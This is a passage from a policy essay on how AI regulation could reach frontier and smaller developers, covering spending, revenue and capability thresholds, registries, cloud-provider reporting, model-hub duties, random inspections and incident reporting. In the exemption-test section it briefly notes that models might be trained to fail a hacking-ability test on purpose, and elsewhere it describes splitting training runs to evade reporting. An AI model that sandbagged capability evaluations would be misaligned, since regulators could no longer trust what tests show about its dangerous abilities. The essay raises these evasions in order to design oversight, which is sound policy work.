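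The words "plans to spend" bring in some new entrants early. A start-up that has just raised $3 billion and plans to spend half of it this year would have duties before it had a model or a customer. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the same start-up would not reach the upper tiers until it had revenue. In an earlier draft, even the lowest tier applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

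A yearly spending threshold also leaves a gap, because a company that spends $900 million every year never qualifies. The July bill totals spending over 36 months and recalculates on the first of each month, so that company would pass the bill's $1 billion test after about 14 months. A law could combine the bill's 36-month period with Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of future plans.

A company might try to escape oversight by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such an arrangement would be obvious. The law would still need careful wording. The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives counts affiliates' spending, but it defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might exclude a subsidiary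 that the company owns directly. This is probably a drafting error that Congress could easily fix.

A spending threshold would impose no costs on small developers, but it would also give officials no information about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that "we do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They consider separate rules for the firms that make such models, but these would work only if there were few such firms. They also consider controls on possessing powerful models, which could threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

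DeepSeek shows how soon the problem can arise. The computing for V3 cost somewhat more than $11 million, by the earlier estimate. Fifty times that is still well below $1 billion, so a spending threshold would probably have missed DeepSeek when it released R1.

### Waiting for revenue

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and stands to gain if the law exempts them, prefers revenue thresholds. Writing for the firm in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) point out that a model's cost is hard to determine. If one developer spends $40 million on a base model and another spends $10 million fine-tuning it, the second developer's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the base model's cost is included. They put the final training run of one small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 at under $1,000,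 and all the research behind the model, including Meta's, at close to $1 billion.

Revenue is much easier to look up, and a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. But the difficulty of dividing up a model's cost is an argument against thresholds based on that cost, and it has little force against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, under which each company counts only its own spending.

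Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects to measures such as the number of users because officials can know them only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Revenue has the same problem, as the delay under California's threshold showed.

Appenzeller and Perault also favour very high thresholds. They cite a Texas proposal's $100 billion threshold as one that would still separate start-ups from larger companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of slightly more than $100 billion in 2026, so the Texas threshold would probably have exempted both.

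### Defining the frontier by ability

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress have CAISI, the federal testing office, define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and update the definition regularly. Two equally capable models would then have the same legal status, even if one took a hundredth of the other's compute to train. Harmless models would also be exempt from the rules. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

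Which models a law covers depends largely on how it defines "frontier". Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops that two Washington research groups held in 2023, distinguish models more advanced than any before them from models above a certain level of risk. Maldonado wants the definition to follow "today's technological frontier". Like the August framework, this could exclude a model that only matched last year's best. A fixed level of ability would avoid this problem. For example, the law could cover any model that completes the simulated 32-step network attack at least once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did.

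Someone still has to test the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one gives them new duties. Transformer adds that expensive tests on every new model would ruin many start-ups. Officials could solve both problems for open-weight models by downloading and testing them themselves. But CAISI and its British counterpart needed a week to test K3, so they couldn't test thousands of models this way.

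Transformer, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute as a first filter. Developers would test every model above a threshold for dangerous abilities, and the law would restrict only the models that failed. This would spare small developers the expense of testing but leave their models untested. *Beyond Training* points out that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations may be able to match the abilities of one trained with 10²⁶ if it is given much more computing time in use. At the rental price used earlier, a filter low enough to catch the smaller model would apply to training runs costing about $700,000, which many start-ups can afford.

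Toner and Fist also describe covering many companies at first and letting them earn an exemption. American copyright law does something similar for websites that remove infringing material when someone complains. For AI, a start-up above a low compute threshold could run a short automatic test of its model's hacking ability and be exempt if the model scored low enough. Developers might deliberately train models to fail the test, so officials would have to repeat it on some models.

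### A national registry that buyers check

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models in July 2023. As Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes it, a developer that wanted to deploy such a model in the country would have to disclose:

- its training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data
- the nature and sources of that data
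- the tests that the developer has run
- what the developer knows about the model's abilities and risks

The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, and the government would keep the information confidential. Registration alone would take little work because a well-run developer should already know everything it has to report. The long waits in China come mainly from official testing, which Hadfield's registry would not include.

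Businesses that buy a model or its services would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. An unregistered developer, domestic or foreign, could therefore lose customers even if officials had never heard of it. If a model proved dangerous, officials could suspend its registration and quickly cut off commercial use. If such a registry had existed, Cursor would have had to check that K2.5 was on it before building Composer 2.

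The check depends on a purchase, but anyone can download open weights for free. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a downloaded model internally should have to check it. She considers the question less pressing on the grounds that open-weight models are much smaller than GPT-4, and the registry would start just above GPT-4's size. Measured by compute, that is out of date, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵.

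Hadfield argues that a registry is useful even before safety standards exist, because governments cannot write good standards until they know what developers are building, and the registry's staff would gain the expertise to write them. The July FRONTIER Act also includes a public registry, but only large frontier developers would have to register, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

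### A short entry for smaller developers

Detailed proposals for registering smaller developers are scarce. A minimal registry entry might contain a contact address, the model's name and release date, its parent model, a rough compute estimate and a hash of the weights. Officials would not test or approve the model, so the developer could release it the day they registered it.

Lawmakers could limit the duty to register to widely used models. On Hugging Face, about 44,000 models account for 99.2% of downloads. At 15 minutes an entry, registering them would take developers 11,000 hours, compared with 750,000 hours for all 3 million public models. Closed models would need a different measure of use, such as the number of customers.

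Developers with something to hide would still not file, nor would many careless ones, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch criminals. The entries would be more useful when officials find a flaw in a popular open-weight model and need to reach the honest firms that built on it.

### Reports from cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written later that year, Dean Ball asked how a cloud company could know what a model would be able to do before anyone had trained it. Ball expected the department to finalise the rule, but it had not done so when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and no final version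 seems to have followed. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required checks on customers that bought enough computing to train a covered model.

Toner and Fist suggest a light version, in which cloud companies identify only customers that use very large amounts of computing and ask them what it is for. This could reveal a well-funded start-up that has published nothing, without burdening small developers. It would miss companies that own their chips or rent them abroad, and the $30 fine-tuning run would use far too little computing to be reported.

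Developers could also avoid the reports by splitting a model's training among several cloud companies, since each company knows only about the computing it sells. Suppose a cloud company must report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that needs 3 × 10²⁶ could divide the work equally among four companies, each of which would provide 7.5 × 10²⁵ and report nothing. Toner and Fist compare this to bank customers who split up large sums because American banks must report transactions above $10,000. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would make splitting harder, because the same developer would need about 300 cloud companies. But the companies would also have to report many more ordinary customers.

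Training across distant sites is difficult because each site works on different text and then has to combine its changes to the model's parameters with those from the other sites. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, one set of changes is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If each round of training takes 10 seconds, the chips would be idle most of the time. If the sites exchange changes only once every 100 rounds, the chips are idle for 160 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work, or about 14% of the time. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

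Ball did not know in 2024 whether developers could split a training run between data centres with different owners. Large labs have a legitimate reason to use several sites, because it is easier to find two gigawatts of power in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one. If one cloud company owns all five sites, it can add up the customer's use. If several companies own them, a government office could combine their figures by matching company registration numbers, unless the developer had rented the chips through firms that seemed unconnected.

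Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it. That is reassuring about the largest training runs, but less so about cheaper ones like DeepSeek V3's, which cost $5.6 million. Toner and Fist warn that heavy requirements for cloud companies could drive developers to scattered or less advanced chips, which officials would find harder to monitor. That risk is a good reason to keep the checks light.

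### Duties on model hubs

Hubs can reach the fine-tuners that cloud companies would miss. A law could require a large hub to ask each uploader to name the parent model and give a working contact address, keep the answers, and pass on warnings about a flawed parent to everyone who had built on it. Hubs could collect the short registry entry at the same time, so developers would not have to file twice. Chinese app stores already do something similar when they ask for a filing number before listing an app.

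Uploaders would spend a few extra minutes, though some hobbyists would dislike giving up their anonymity. That concern would be smaller if contact details stayed private unless officials had a specific reason to ask for them. The hub would have more to do, especially if it also had to check the declared parent with a provenance test.

Uploaders can move to another hub when one bans their models. After Civitai banned models of real people, thousands of those models reappeared on Hugging Face. Applying the same duties to every large hub would leave uploaders fewer places to go. Some would turn to small sites or private groups, where their models would probably have fewer users.

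### How many random checks officials would need

Officials could also choose developers at random and examine their models. Suppose 1% of developers have a serious problem and a check always finds it. The chance that n checks all miss is 0.99ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of finding at least one case:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Officials would therefore need 299 checks, or about 300. The number rises if the problem is rarer or the checks are less reliable:

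| Developers with a serious problem | Checks needed if each finds every problem | Checks needed if each finds half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of developers, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks are enough for 20,000 developers or for 2 million. If each check took three working days, four full-time inspectors could finish them in about a year. At 300 checks a year, each developer on a list of 20,000 would be checked about once every 67 years on average, so the burden would be very small.

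If 200 of those 20,000 developers had the problem, 300 random checks would find about three of them and miss the rest, so random checks are mainly useful for measuring how common the problem is. If officials found nothing in 300 reliable checks, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the developers had it. To find more of the dangerous models, officials could take a separate sample from developers that had altered the most capable open-weight models. If 5% of those developers had a serious problem, 59 checks would probably find at least one case.

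Developers might reasonably object to being inspected when nobody suspects them of anything. Officials can do most of the inspection of an open-weight model without contacting its developer. To inspect a closed model, they would need a legal right to test it, with limits on what else they could demand. They would also need a list of developers to sample from. Model hub accounts, cloud customer records and app stores would each supply part of that list, but a developer missing from all three would never be chosen.

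### Incident reports from anyone

An open system, unlike the public channels in the three states, would require officials to review reports about any model, whether they came from victims, hospitals, security firms or a developer's own staff. On the form, people would state what happened, which model was involved, what it was built from and what evidence exists. *Beyond Training* looks for lessons in similar systems for aviation and drug safety.

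A small developer would not have to do anything unless a report named its model. False reports could hurt it badly, particularly if they came from a competitor. Officials could reduce that risk by asking for evidence and hearing from the developer before publishing anything.

Officials would also need to adjust the totals for the number of users, because popular models attract more reports. Suppose one model has 40 reports and 10 million users, while another has 5 reports and 20,000 users. The first has 4 reports per million users and the second has 250, so the second deserves attention first. Nobody knows how many people use an open-weight model, so officials would have to estimate the number roughly from downloads.

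Open reporting depends on somebody noticing harm and connecting it to a model. It should work best for frequent harms such as fraud, computer break-ins and fake sexual images, where early cases can lead officials to a developer they had never heard of. It would help much less with a biological attack, since there might be no earlier incidents involving the same model.
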